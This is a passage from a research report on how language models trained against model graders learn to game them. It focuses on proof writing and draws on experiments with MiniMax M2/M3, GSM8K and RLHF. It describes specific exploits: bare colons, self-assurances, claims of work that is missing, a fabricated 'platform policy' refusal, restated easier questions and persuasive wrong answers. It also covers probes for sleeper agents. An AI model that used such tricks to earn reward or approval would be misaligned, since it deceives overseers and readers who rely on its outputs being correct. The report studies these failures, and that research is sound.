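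To teach the proof-writing model to repair proofs, the researchers gave it a flawed proof with its critique and sampled several corrected versions. They then trained the model further on the versions that the layered grader accepted. Chen and colleagues write that a version had to receive the verdict "no errors", but MiniMax writes that versions with "minor gaps" also qualified. If MiniMax is right, the model also learned from proofs with known gaps.

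MiniMax combined proof writing, checking and repair in one released model. Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that these skills all follow the same standard of correctness. But the shared standard also means that if all three graders missed an error, the writer would get a reward for it, the checker would learn to accept it, and the repair data would contain it.

### The search for a final proof

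On a contest problem, M3 first writes 32 proofs, checks each one four times and scores it by the lowest mark. It then runs up to ten rounds of improvement, stopping early once two proofs have full marks. In each round, it picks four promising but imperfect proofs and writes two new versions of each, one that fixes the listed errors and one that tries a different approach. The best four proofs then enter a knockout tournament, in which M3 compares two proofs at a time and picks the winner by a majority of three votes.

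This search also selects for proofs that pass a grader, though it changes no weights. A full search produces up to 112 proofs. If all of them were wrong and each had a 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 68% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore require two proofs with full marks. This rule helps with the grader's random mistakes but much less with its blind spots, because the second proof can contain the same error as the first.

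| | IMO 2025 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M3, single attempt | 27/42 | 26/42 |
| M3 with search | 35/42 | 36/42 |

Both scores with search reach the threshold for a human gold medal, but they come from MiniMax's own evaluation, not official contest marking. Chen and colleagues report that a later "expert review" of the final proofs found all nine with full marks to be complete and correct. They don't name the reviewers there, and since the "expert judge" for M2 was apparently a language model, it is unclear whether these experts were mathematicians.

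At least one of the nine proofs called "complete and correct" contains a false statement. The solution to Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO considers the six points with positive whole coordinates and x + y ≤ 4, and claims that any three of them in a straight line lie on x + y = 4. But (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3) lie on the line x = 1. The mistake is harmless because the argument relies only on every such line being horizontal, vertical or parallel to x + y = 0, which is true. A human marker might well deduct nothing for it.

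The review also found that M3 relied heavily on long case analyses, even for routine problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict grader, which gave the highest reward to the most defensible argument. Long case analyses are much better than vague assertions, but their overuse shows that the grader still shapes how the model writes.

A bias toward certain styles also persisted in the tournament. For Problem 2 of the 2026 USA olympiad, the search found a proof worth 6 points out of 7, but M3 selected one worth 2 points because of its style.

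These results make it plausible that the repair worked, but they don't measure its effect, because the base model, the grader, the training stages and the search all changed between M2 and M3. The nine final proofs also aren't comparable with the 30 from M2, because each of the nine was the best result of a long search, whereas the 30 were ordinary attempts from training. A direct test would be to have mathematicians mark a random sample of top-scoring proofs from M3's training.

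### Other training runs

*QED-Nano* trained a much smaller model with a set-up similar to M2's. Its grader was a single small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with marking schemes written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The training used no KL penalty. Outputs grew longer, as in M2, but *QED-Nano* describes the reward as stable, and scores on two separate sets of proof problems rose along with the reward. The paper notes that outputs also grew during the training of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. R1 learned mainly from checks of final answers, so longer outputs alone are weak evidence that a model is exploiting a proof grader.

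Some choices in *QED-Nano* may have reduced the pressure toward persuasive but wrong proofs. The marking schemes list common failures that earn no credit, which should catch some of the bluffs that worked in M2. The researchers also removed problems on which no attempt succeeded, where any wrong proofs the grader accepted would have had no correct proofs to compete with them. But a model grader decided which attempts had succeeded, so a problem would have stayed in if the only proof it accepted was wrong. An earlier training stage used 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, and the researchers kept the incorrect ones because they might still teach something about writing proofs.

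Larger systems have higher reported scores on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model SU-01, from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), learned from a model grader that scores complete proofs. It scored 57.6% directly and 70.2% with additional search. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 72.9% for a model that writes, checks and refines its proofs. These scores don't show whether grader exploitation occurred during training, because they measure the finished systems and not how many of the rewarded proofs were wrong.

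*Nemotron-Cascade 2* allows a limited check of its grading. The researchers also ran DeepSeekMath-V2 and scored its proofs with the same grader they used for their own model. The grader gave those proofs 78.6% overall, while the benchmark's leaderboard lists a score of 80.2% from human experts. On the harder half of the problems, the grader gave 57.7% and the experts gave 61.9%. So the grader was not too generous on average. But errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, and a grader that is accurate on one model's proofs may still miss errors in another's.

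The most recent system was tested on problems that were new at the time. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two specialised versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their system scored 30 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, enough for gold. They released the submitted solutions, so mathematicians can check the final proofs. They also released the two models, the training data and the code, so other researchers with enough computing power could repeat the training, save the highest-scoring proofs as it runs, and give those to mathematicians too.

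## What do models learn to write when a language model sets the reward?

In MiniMax's M2 run, the second grader made mathematical mistakes, so nobody knows exactly how many of the rewarded proofs were wrong. School arithmetic and trivia questions have known answers, so researchers can measure how far a grader's rewards depart from correctness. In experiments on such questions, and in a few on open-ended tasks, the exploits ranged from a stray colon to wrong answers that look right.

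### Symbols and formatting

The crudest exploits contain no argument. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the model often wrote only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the model grader consistently rewarded. In follow-up tests on several datasets and language models, a lone colon was often enough to get a positive grade.

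Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems with numerical answers. The grader was a model three times as large, and its prompt included the correct answer, so it only had to compare two numbers. The trained model still learned to use odd formatting (brackets and tags) that earned high rewards for wrong answers, and its true accuracy collapsed.

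Larger graders have similar weaknesses. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained four small models on four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs went wrong. In that run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to the reference answer. After about 400 steps, its score on SimpleQA, a trivia set not used in training, rose from about 5% to 95%. In a separate check of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the right one, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model.

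The model had learned to write long answers with headers, bullet points and bold text. When Su ran the grader five times on the same answers, 95–97% of them got the same grade every time, so the grader's mistakes were systematic. Su also asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullets to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the accepted share rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-4o correcting answers as it reformatted them. A stronger reformatting model raised the share to 20.0%, which is consistent with that explanation.

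Su considers the exploit a matter of style, but 55% of the trained model's HotpotQA answers also had a made-up "Key context" section, so the exploit included false content. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. That is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because 15 of the 16 original runs were also fine. If one run in 16 goes wrong, 20 runs in a row would all be clean 28% of the time.

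### Assurances

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model grade itself. Qwen3-4B-Base solved GSM8K problems and was then asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from 30% to over 90%. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became full of phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times.

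Adding three other models as graders and averaging their rewards didn't prevent the collapse. An average is a weak safeguard because a phrase can raise it without fooling every grader. MiniMax's rule for M3 is stricter because it takes the lowest score.

Giving the grader some correct answers helped. Accuracy stayed stable when the grader's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts think these problems anchor the grader's judgment of what is correct. It may also help that the reward is the logarithm of the grader's probability of "Yes". Suppose a stock phrase raises that probability from 0.95 to 0.99 on an ordinary problem, which adds about 0.04 to the reward. On a problem where the prompt includes the answer, a wrong solution with the same phrase might get a probability of 0.001. Its reward would then be about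 6.9 lower than that of a correct solution at 0.99, so one such problem can outweigh the gains from 99 ordinary ones.

For proofs, the equivalent would be to have mathematicians mark a small share of the attempts. One percent of the 160,000 proofs in the training run imagined earlier is 1,600, which would take the 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus about nine days. That seems feasible, though the judges would have to mark the proofs during training, and their marks would correct only the errors they noticed.

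Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most elaborate assurances, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their tasks were general requests with no correct answer, such as writing an essay. In place of correct answers, they used scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller models to imitate these scores, then used the smaller models as graders.

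Some of the small graders scored proofs without reasoning first. Models trained against them ended with nearly perfect scores from the grader but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, and using a larger grader only delayed this. Other graders, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, reasoned before scoring. Both scores rose for models trained against these graders, but the training no longer looked successful once the researchers read the outputs.

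Given a prompt for 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, the trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a fake marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the instructions for the grader, gpt-oss-120b, to counter the strategy, but it still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader in a public benchmark called Arena-Hard, where the trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

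### Missing work

An answer can also earn credit for work that it mentions but doesn't include. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B checking each answer against a marking scheme. One question required a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a constraint on spacing. One model's answer included statements that the distribution "is derived", that every section was clearly labelled, and that the response met the criteria. It received full marks, while an answer with actual formulas, from a differently trained model, got 0.648.

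By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for claims of this kind. Wang and colleagues then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The grader could evidently detect much of the missing content, but only when instructed to check for it.

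The model probably learned the exploit in an earlier training stage, when it imitated complete answers by a larger model that had seen the marking scheme and been told to maximise the score. Wang and colleagues also tried a first stage in which the larger model instead guided the smaller one's own answers token by token. The search then flagged only 1.7% of the answers, and regrading hardly changed the score. This fits the selection argument, since training can reinforce a habit only if the model already has it to some degree.

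Dropping the instruction to maximise the score didn't prevent exploits. In a run without that instruction, the model learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote that one should "provide a quantitative example" and "discuss the performance implications", and scored 30 out of 30.

Some graders supply missing work themselves. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded it for matching the abstract of a real paper. The model sometimes wrote a placeholder, "... the answer part ...", where the idea should have been. The grader had the abstract in its prompt, so it filled in the idea while reasoning, judged it a match, and gave full reward.

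A proof grader with a reference solution is in much the same position. Ma and colleagues found that the reference helps the grader recognise errors, but the grader can also use it to fill in a gap that the proof leaves.

Salimi and colleagues improved their grader by having several models debate each idea. On 177 ideas labelled by experts, the share of accepted ideas that deserved acceptance rose from 85% to 100%. But they had tested over fifty prompting strategies and checked every change on the same 177 ideas, so the 100% is probably too high.

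In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the grader compared two responses and picked the better one. The trained model learned to supplement the user's request with requirements that its own response met but the other might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. The equivalent in mathematics would be to restate the theorem in a slightly easier form and correctly prove that version.

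### Plausible wrong answers

An ordinary-looking wrong answer is the exploit most like a persuasive false proof. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on GSM8K using its own judgments as the reward, without showing it the true answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted, so the false positive rate was at least 93%, compared with at least 65% at the start.

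The plausible wrong answers also passed graders from other model families, and a strict panel of three families still accepted 55% of them. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on one model's quirks. But adults can easily check GSM8K problems, so the answers might not fool a person who works through the arithmetic.

### Which exploits would survive a human reader?

None of these experiments gave proofs to mathematicians, so the last column of the table is a judgment and not a measurement.

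| Exploit | Seen by | Would a careful reader of a proof notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stray symbols, bare openers, odd tags | *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*; Ackermann and colleagues | Yes, immediately |
| Headers, bullets, made-up context | Su | The layout wouldn't matter, but the reader would have to check the context |
| Assurances and self-praise | Rentschler and Roberts; Liu and colleagues | Usually, unless they are as brief as "clearly" |
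| Claims of a derivation that is missing | Wang and colleagues | Yes, by looking for it |
| A gap that the grader fills in | Salimi and colleagues | Not always, if the missing step seems routine |
| A changed question | Liu and colleagues | Only by comparing the proof with the original statement |
| A plausible wrong answer | Zhou | Only by checking the step that fails |

Symbols and self-praise would probably make a human reader less likely to accept a proof. Gaps are more dangerous, because mathematicians routinely leave out steps they expect the reader to supply. An expert who reads "by a similar argument" may think of an argument that works in a related case and move on. The placeholder that fooled Salimi and colleagues' grader would not fool a human reader, but a gap in the right place, in the usual wording, could do so for the same reason.

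### Why are most measured exploits crude?

One reason is that a crude exploit, such as a header or a stock phrase, can earn reward on every problem, so each update strengthens the same habit. A fallacy about divisibility helps on only a few problems, and the model has to learn a different one for geometry.

The tasks also leave little room for subtlety. When a grader is given the right number, a wrong number can pass only if something disrupts the comparison. Proofs are different because there are many ways to write a correct one, and the grader has to follow the argument.

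Crude exploits are also easier to find. Su noticed a sudden jump in a graph, and Wang and colleagues searched for telltale phrases. Answers without those phrases kept their original scores, even if they contained another exploit. An argument with a hidden error has no such phrase, and if such arguments spread slowly through a training run, the rising scores would look like progress.

Removing the crude exploits would help, but could leave the subtle ones. Suppose that on a hard problem 1% of a model's attempts are correct, 5% use a crude trick that the grader accepts, and 0.5% contain a subtle error that it also accepts. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, in the limit where the reward dominates, 15% of the trained model's proofs are correct, 77% use the trick and 8% contain the subtle error. If the developers fix the grader so that it rejects the trick, accuracy rises to 67%,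 but the other 33% of proofs all contain the subtle error.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often lie at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the answer would lose the reward. Their method penalises steep changes in the average reward as the model's weights move, which steers training toward flatter regions, and it prevented the collapse in their GSM8K run. Odd tags may be exploits of this kind, because removing one tag may break the exploit. But the grader might accept a persuasive false lemma however the model words it, so that exploit would lie on a broad plateau that the method may not steer training away from. Ackermann and colleagues write that they don't show whether the method prevents convergence to flat but incorrect regions.

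A rule against a known trick does nothing about other errors, including subtle ones. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards against the tricks they saw in early tests, but the model still learned its strategy of refusal and invented policy. Giving the grader true answers, as Rentschler and Roberts did, works against every wrong answer, whether crude or subtle.

### How much depends on the reference grader?

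When no true answers exist, researchers measure exploitation by using a reference grader to judge whether answers deserved their reward. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. They studied marking schemes written by language models, using tasks that require a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written scheme gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence didn't provide this probability scored 36.

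A second language model, which saw the scheme and was told to score as high as possible, wrote the 0.0% answer. A reference grader then checked the answer against a list of what the evidence does and doesn't allow. A scheme counted as exploited if the answer broke these limits and still scored at least as high as the honest answer.

Qin and colleagues took 45 schemes for deliberately difficult tasks, with the answers and their scores, and changed only the reference grader:

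| Reference grader | Schemes counted as exploited |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

The other two graders also flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, so the graders disagree only about the rest. Nobody has established which grader was right. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of the 45 honest answers, which suggests it was too strict, but an audit found that some of the supposedly honest answers didn't meet every requirement on the list. In an earlier check of 40 answers, Opus agreed with a human on 38, but the human was one of the benchmark's authors and the only rater.

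These percentages don't predict what training would do, because the model that wrote the answers was trying to cheat. In a small test without such a model, Qin and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers per task and picked the highest-scoring one. The sample included at least one honest answer in 13 of 18 tasks, and the scheme picked an honest answer in all 13. Choosing the best of five answers puts far less pressure on a marking scheme than hundreds of training steps would, but the result shows that a flawed scheme can still be useful.

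The same uncertainty applies to the figures from training runs, including those for M2. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference grader was also fooled, so its scores alone would have shown no exploitation. This was especially likely because the training graders had learned from the reference grader's reasoning and could have missed the same errors.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three frontier models from different families as the reference, to depend less on any single model. Like M3's three graders, the models in such a panel can still share blind spots, and Zhou's wrong answers show that these can matter even in school arithmetic.

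## Do people miss more errors after a model is trained on human approval?

Most of the exploits in the last section worked on language models, and a careful human reader would catch many of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also make errors harder for people to catch, using reading comprehension and programming tasks with known answers. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers.

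### The experiment

Each question in the reading task was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had judged one answer correct, and the other was the most popular wrong answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34. The reading task used Llama-2-7B and the programming task used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, both small models.

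During training, the researchers used three substitutes for human graders. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. The programming task had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study mostly tried programs on a few simple inputs. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

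Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to reading questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged programs. They had 3 minutes per reading question, with the passage visible, and 10 minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Their verdicts weren't used in training, so the experiment tests whether other readers also miss the errors that a training grader misses. The claim at the start of this report is about experts, whereas these evaluators were non-experts with little time.

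### More wrong answers accepted

| Task and training reward | False positive rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's best-known figures are increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the false positive rate. These are percentage points: the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one case and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the other. In relative terms, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 60% in both cases.

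The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question in the reading task had two options, so both versions picked the same wrong answer. The increase in that task must come from the arguments, since the questions and the wrong answers were the same.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in their error rate either. The increase was also widespread, affecting 71–76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers.

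Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, a wrong argument was often easy to reject. The model might cite irrelevant evidence, or start by defending answer A and end by defending B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. When asked about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

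The wrong programs changed in a similar way, with fewer helper functions, more tangled control flow, and fewer of the slips that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, and the evaluator spotted a missing condition because the code was clearly structured. The trained model's version passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow the code, wrote three tests instead, and approved the program when it passed them all.

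In both tasks, training removed the cues that people used to recognise bad work. A mathematician who tests a doubtful lemma on small cases relies on a similar cue, but the false claim about odd squares in MiniMax's run would have passed that test.

Wen and colleagues also asked whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, could find the misleading outputs. One existing method builds a probe from the difference between the activations for a true and a false statement, such as "yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you a helpful AI?". This method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given a flawed and a sound program chosen at random, the probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time.

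Even an improved version of the probe did little better than chance on the programs from the RLHF experiment. Wen and colleagues conclude that accidental misleading behaviour can differ in kind from behaviour that researchers plant. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent switches between two modes, and the probe can detect the switch. A model that has gradually come to favour convincing answers may have no separate internal state for the wrong ones.

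### How much of this carries over to proofs?

The time limits make the result hard to apply to mathematicians. Reading 3,700 words takes most people about a quarter of an hour, and the evaluators had three minutes. Even before training, 41–43% of their verdicts were wrong, when guessing would give 50%. People with so little time have to rely on the argument they are given, so a more persuasive one easily misleads them. The programmers also used nearly all of their ten minutes on average. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, and they list not varying skill as a limitation.

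The reading model may also have had little chance to raise its reward by answering more accurately. The paper's overview of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage, and Llama 2 could process only about 4,000 tokens at once. Without the passage, the easiest way to raise the reward would have been to argue more persuasively. The overview may be incomplete, since the paper describes some arguments as citing fragments of the passage. Accuracy also rose when the reward was based on true correctness. But if the passage was missing, the experiment resembles training on theorems that the model mostly cannot prove, and the selection argument implies that results are worst in that case.

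The programming result has a different weakness. The researchers based the reward on the evaluators' habit of running a few easy tests, so it is not very surprising that the trained programs passed a few easy tests. The setup is still fairly realistic, because a reward learned from real human verdicts would also have favored programs that pass such tests. But the experiment only shows what happens when the training grader and the human reader miss the same errors, and doesn't measure how often they do.

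The models are also old. A stronger model can get more of its reward by being right, which should reduce the problem, but its remaining errors may be subtler. A proof differs from both tasks because a reader can, in principle, check every step on the page. The main exception is a citation. If a proof relies on "Theorem 4.2" of another paper, the reader has to trust a text that isn't on the page, much like someone shown an invented quotation from a passage they don't have time to read.

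The experiment is good evidence that training on imperfect approval can make errors harder for hurried people to notice, but only weak evidence about specialists who have a day to read a proof. Evidence about how specialists cope with wrong proofs by language models has to come from research mathematics, where experts read the proofs but don't compare trained and untrained versions of a model.

### First Proof, first round

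In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up naturally in their own research and invited anyone to try them with AI for about a week (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Each question's author had already proved the answer in roughly five pages or less but had never put it online, so a model couldn't look it up. The group called the project an experiment, set no formal grading scheme, and released its own proofs after the deadline.

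In the group's own tests, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two of the proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Several outside submissions looked credible at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the official solutions came out.

OpenAI submitted ten proofs by an internal model, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Within a week the company lowered the number to five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company initially thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Experts gave OpenAI feedback during the project, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them had approved this proof, or what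 the error was.

For some problems, OpenAI's staff chose the attempt they judged best out of several. This favours convincing proofs, as a search guided by a grader does, but the effect is probably small with a few attempts per problem.

Google's system, Aletheia, appeared to solve six problems, though Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about one of them. The article says Google posted answers to all ten problems. But *RMA* (2026), a paper on another system for research mathematics, counts four for which Aletheia has no released solution. If *RMA* is right, Aletheia produced fewer wrong proofs partly because it submitted fewer proofs.

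One of Aletheia's two write-ups for Problem 7 was wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error, which concerns multiplicity, as "highly concealed" and fatal. The write-up also offered a second proof, but it depended on the first, so a reader who took it as independent support for the result would have been misled.

The organisers found the solutions harder to check than they had expected. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the mistakes were often ones that no person who understood the terms would make. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who wasn't involved, said models commonly cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside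 a tedious calculation, where readers easily miss it.

### A signal that no longer works

As Abouzaid's remark suggests, mathematicians normally assume that an author who uses advanced terms fluently understands them, so they don't check every elementary step. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, emphasising the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

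Suppose that four in five sound papers are well written, but only one in five unsound papers are. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by four. If a language model writes sound and unsound proofs equally well, good writing leaves the odds unchanged. Experts who still treat it as evidence of soundness will accept too many wrong proofs, while those who stop will have to spend more time on each proof.

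Bad writing also no longer implies bad mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI trash" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). But another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, expects most of the results in the release to be correct or fixable.

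Tao's point applies to language models in general, whether or not they were trained against a proof grader, since a model can learn to write fluent mathematics by imitating textbooks. Training against a grader that rewards good presentation could make presentation an even weaker sign of correctness, as the standard layouts in MiniMax's run suggest.

### How well do careful experts catch the errors?

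First Proof's second round gives better evidence on this because the organisers arranged formal refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four publicly available systems on ten new problems and got 39 solutions. Thirty specialists reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution went to two or three specialists, so a specialist wrote about three reports on average, mostly at a two-day meeting. That allowed hours per solution, compared with minutes in the RLHF experiment.

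Seventeen solutions passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions, and 22 did not. One of the failures is close to being a persuasive but wrong proof. The problem was to determine whether a randomly fluctuating curve can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that it can't. At the key step, the proof cited a theorem as if it held for *every* starting state, but it holds only for *almost every* one, so there can be exceptions. Closing that gap was the main difficulty of the problem. The editors write that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, but all three referees rejected the proof.

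Other failures followed the pattern Litt had described. On a geometry problem, the same system quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. All three referees noticed. Another of its solutions was pleasant to read and covered easy material at length, but handled the crucial step in a vague paragraph about standard arguments. By contrast, the referees found its solution to a lattice problem poorly written but correct.

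The editors' summaries mention no case of one referee passing a solution that another rejected as wrong. This is modest evidence that the specialists missed few fatal errors. If two referees each independently missed 10% of such errors, they would disagree on about four of the 22 failed solutions on average.

There are several reasons not to rely on that number. Some of the failed solutions included an explicit statement that they were incomplete, so there was little to miss. The referees could ask each other for clarification, which makes their verdicts less independent. They also compared the solutions with the problem authors' own proofs, which readers of a new theorem can't do. If every referee missed the same error, the solution is among the 17 that passed. A third expert who settles disagreements, as in *QEDBENCH*, would not help with such an error, because the referees would have agreed.

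The specialists spent a lot of effort on some of the errors they caught. One solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of linear independence) relied on a claim for which it cited two papers. One paper proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and argued over whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. An expert with less time could reasonably have believed the citation, since the claim is plausible.

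Neither First Proof nor the RLHF experiment measured how often expert mathematicians miss errors in proofs from before and after training against a grader. First Proof tested only finished systems, with no untrained versions for comparison, and the developers hadn't published the relevant details of their training. The closest comparison it offers is between ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil, an academic system that uses mainly the same model but calls it repeatedly and tries to check its citations. ChatGPT alone failed on five of ten problems, and ProofCouncil failed on three of nine.

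One of ProofCouncil's three failures was the matroid solution that the referees argued over. ChatGPT's own attempt at the same problem had the vague paragraph about standard arguments, and the referees agreed to reject it. One would expect this difference if checks remove the obvious errors first and leave the ones that take longer to find. But this is a single problem, and ProofCouncil's checks select among outputs without changing the model. The other two failures don't fit the pattern as well, because one solution was openly unfinished and the other was so unclear that only a few specialists could follow it.

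### What happens without referees

Few proofs by language models get this much attention. Refereeing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take over 7,000 hours, at two reports per manuscript and five hours per report. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts one day after releasing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Of Infobae's two articles, the earlier credits OpenAI with finding the sign error and the later credits outside experts.

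The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this is a poor estimate of the real error rate, because hardly anyone can have read most of them within a day. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant, one of which had a formal proof in Lean. About 42% of the main results in the whole release had one. Infobae also reports that Sutherland is concerned about the results without a formal proof, and expects some of their proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

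## Would models write persuasive wrong proofs without this training?

Models with no known training on proof grades were already writing confident wrong proofs in early 2025, so some of these proofs must have another cause. A wrong proof from a model that did train against a grader doesn't show that the training caused it.

### The 2025 olympiad test

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, and judges with experience of national olympiad teams or team selection marked the proofs. None of the six models in the first round scored above 5%, yet they almost always claimed to have solved the problems. Four of the five models added later did better, with a top score of 30%. Among all 264 attempts, the paper notes only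 two in which a model didn't claim success, both by OpenAI's o3, which conceded that it had no rigorous solution.

The clearest case of a model without this training is the original DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly from checks of final answers. The makers of some other models may have used proof grades without saying so. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2 points out of 42.

The human judges gave these confident proofs very low marks, but the proofs did persuade models acting as graders. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the judges had given them 0.9. Its successor o4-mini came much closer to the human marks, but it overrated the four OpenAI models by 8.5 points on average and the other seven by 2.8. The paper calls this a bias toward OpenAI's models, but it also notes that those models wrote unusually clearly, so o4-mini may have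 favoured clear writing.

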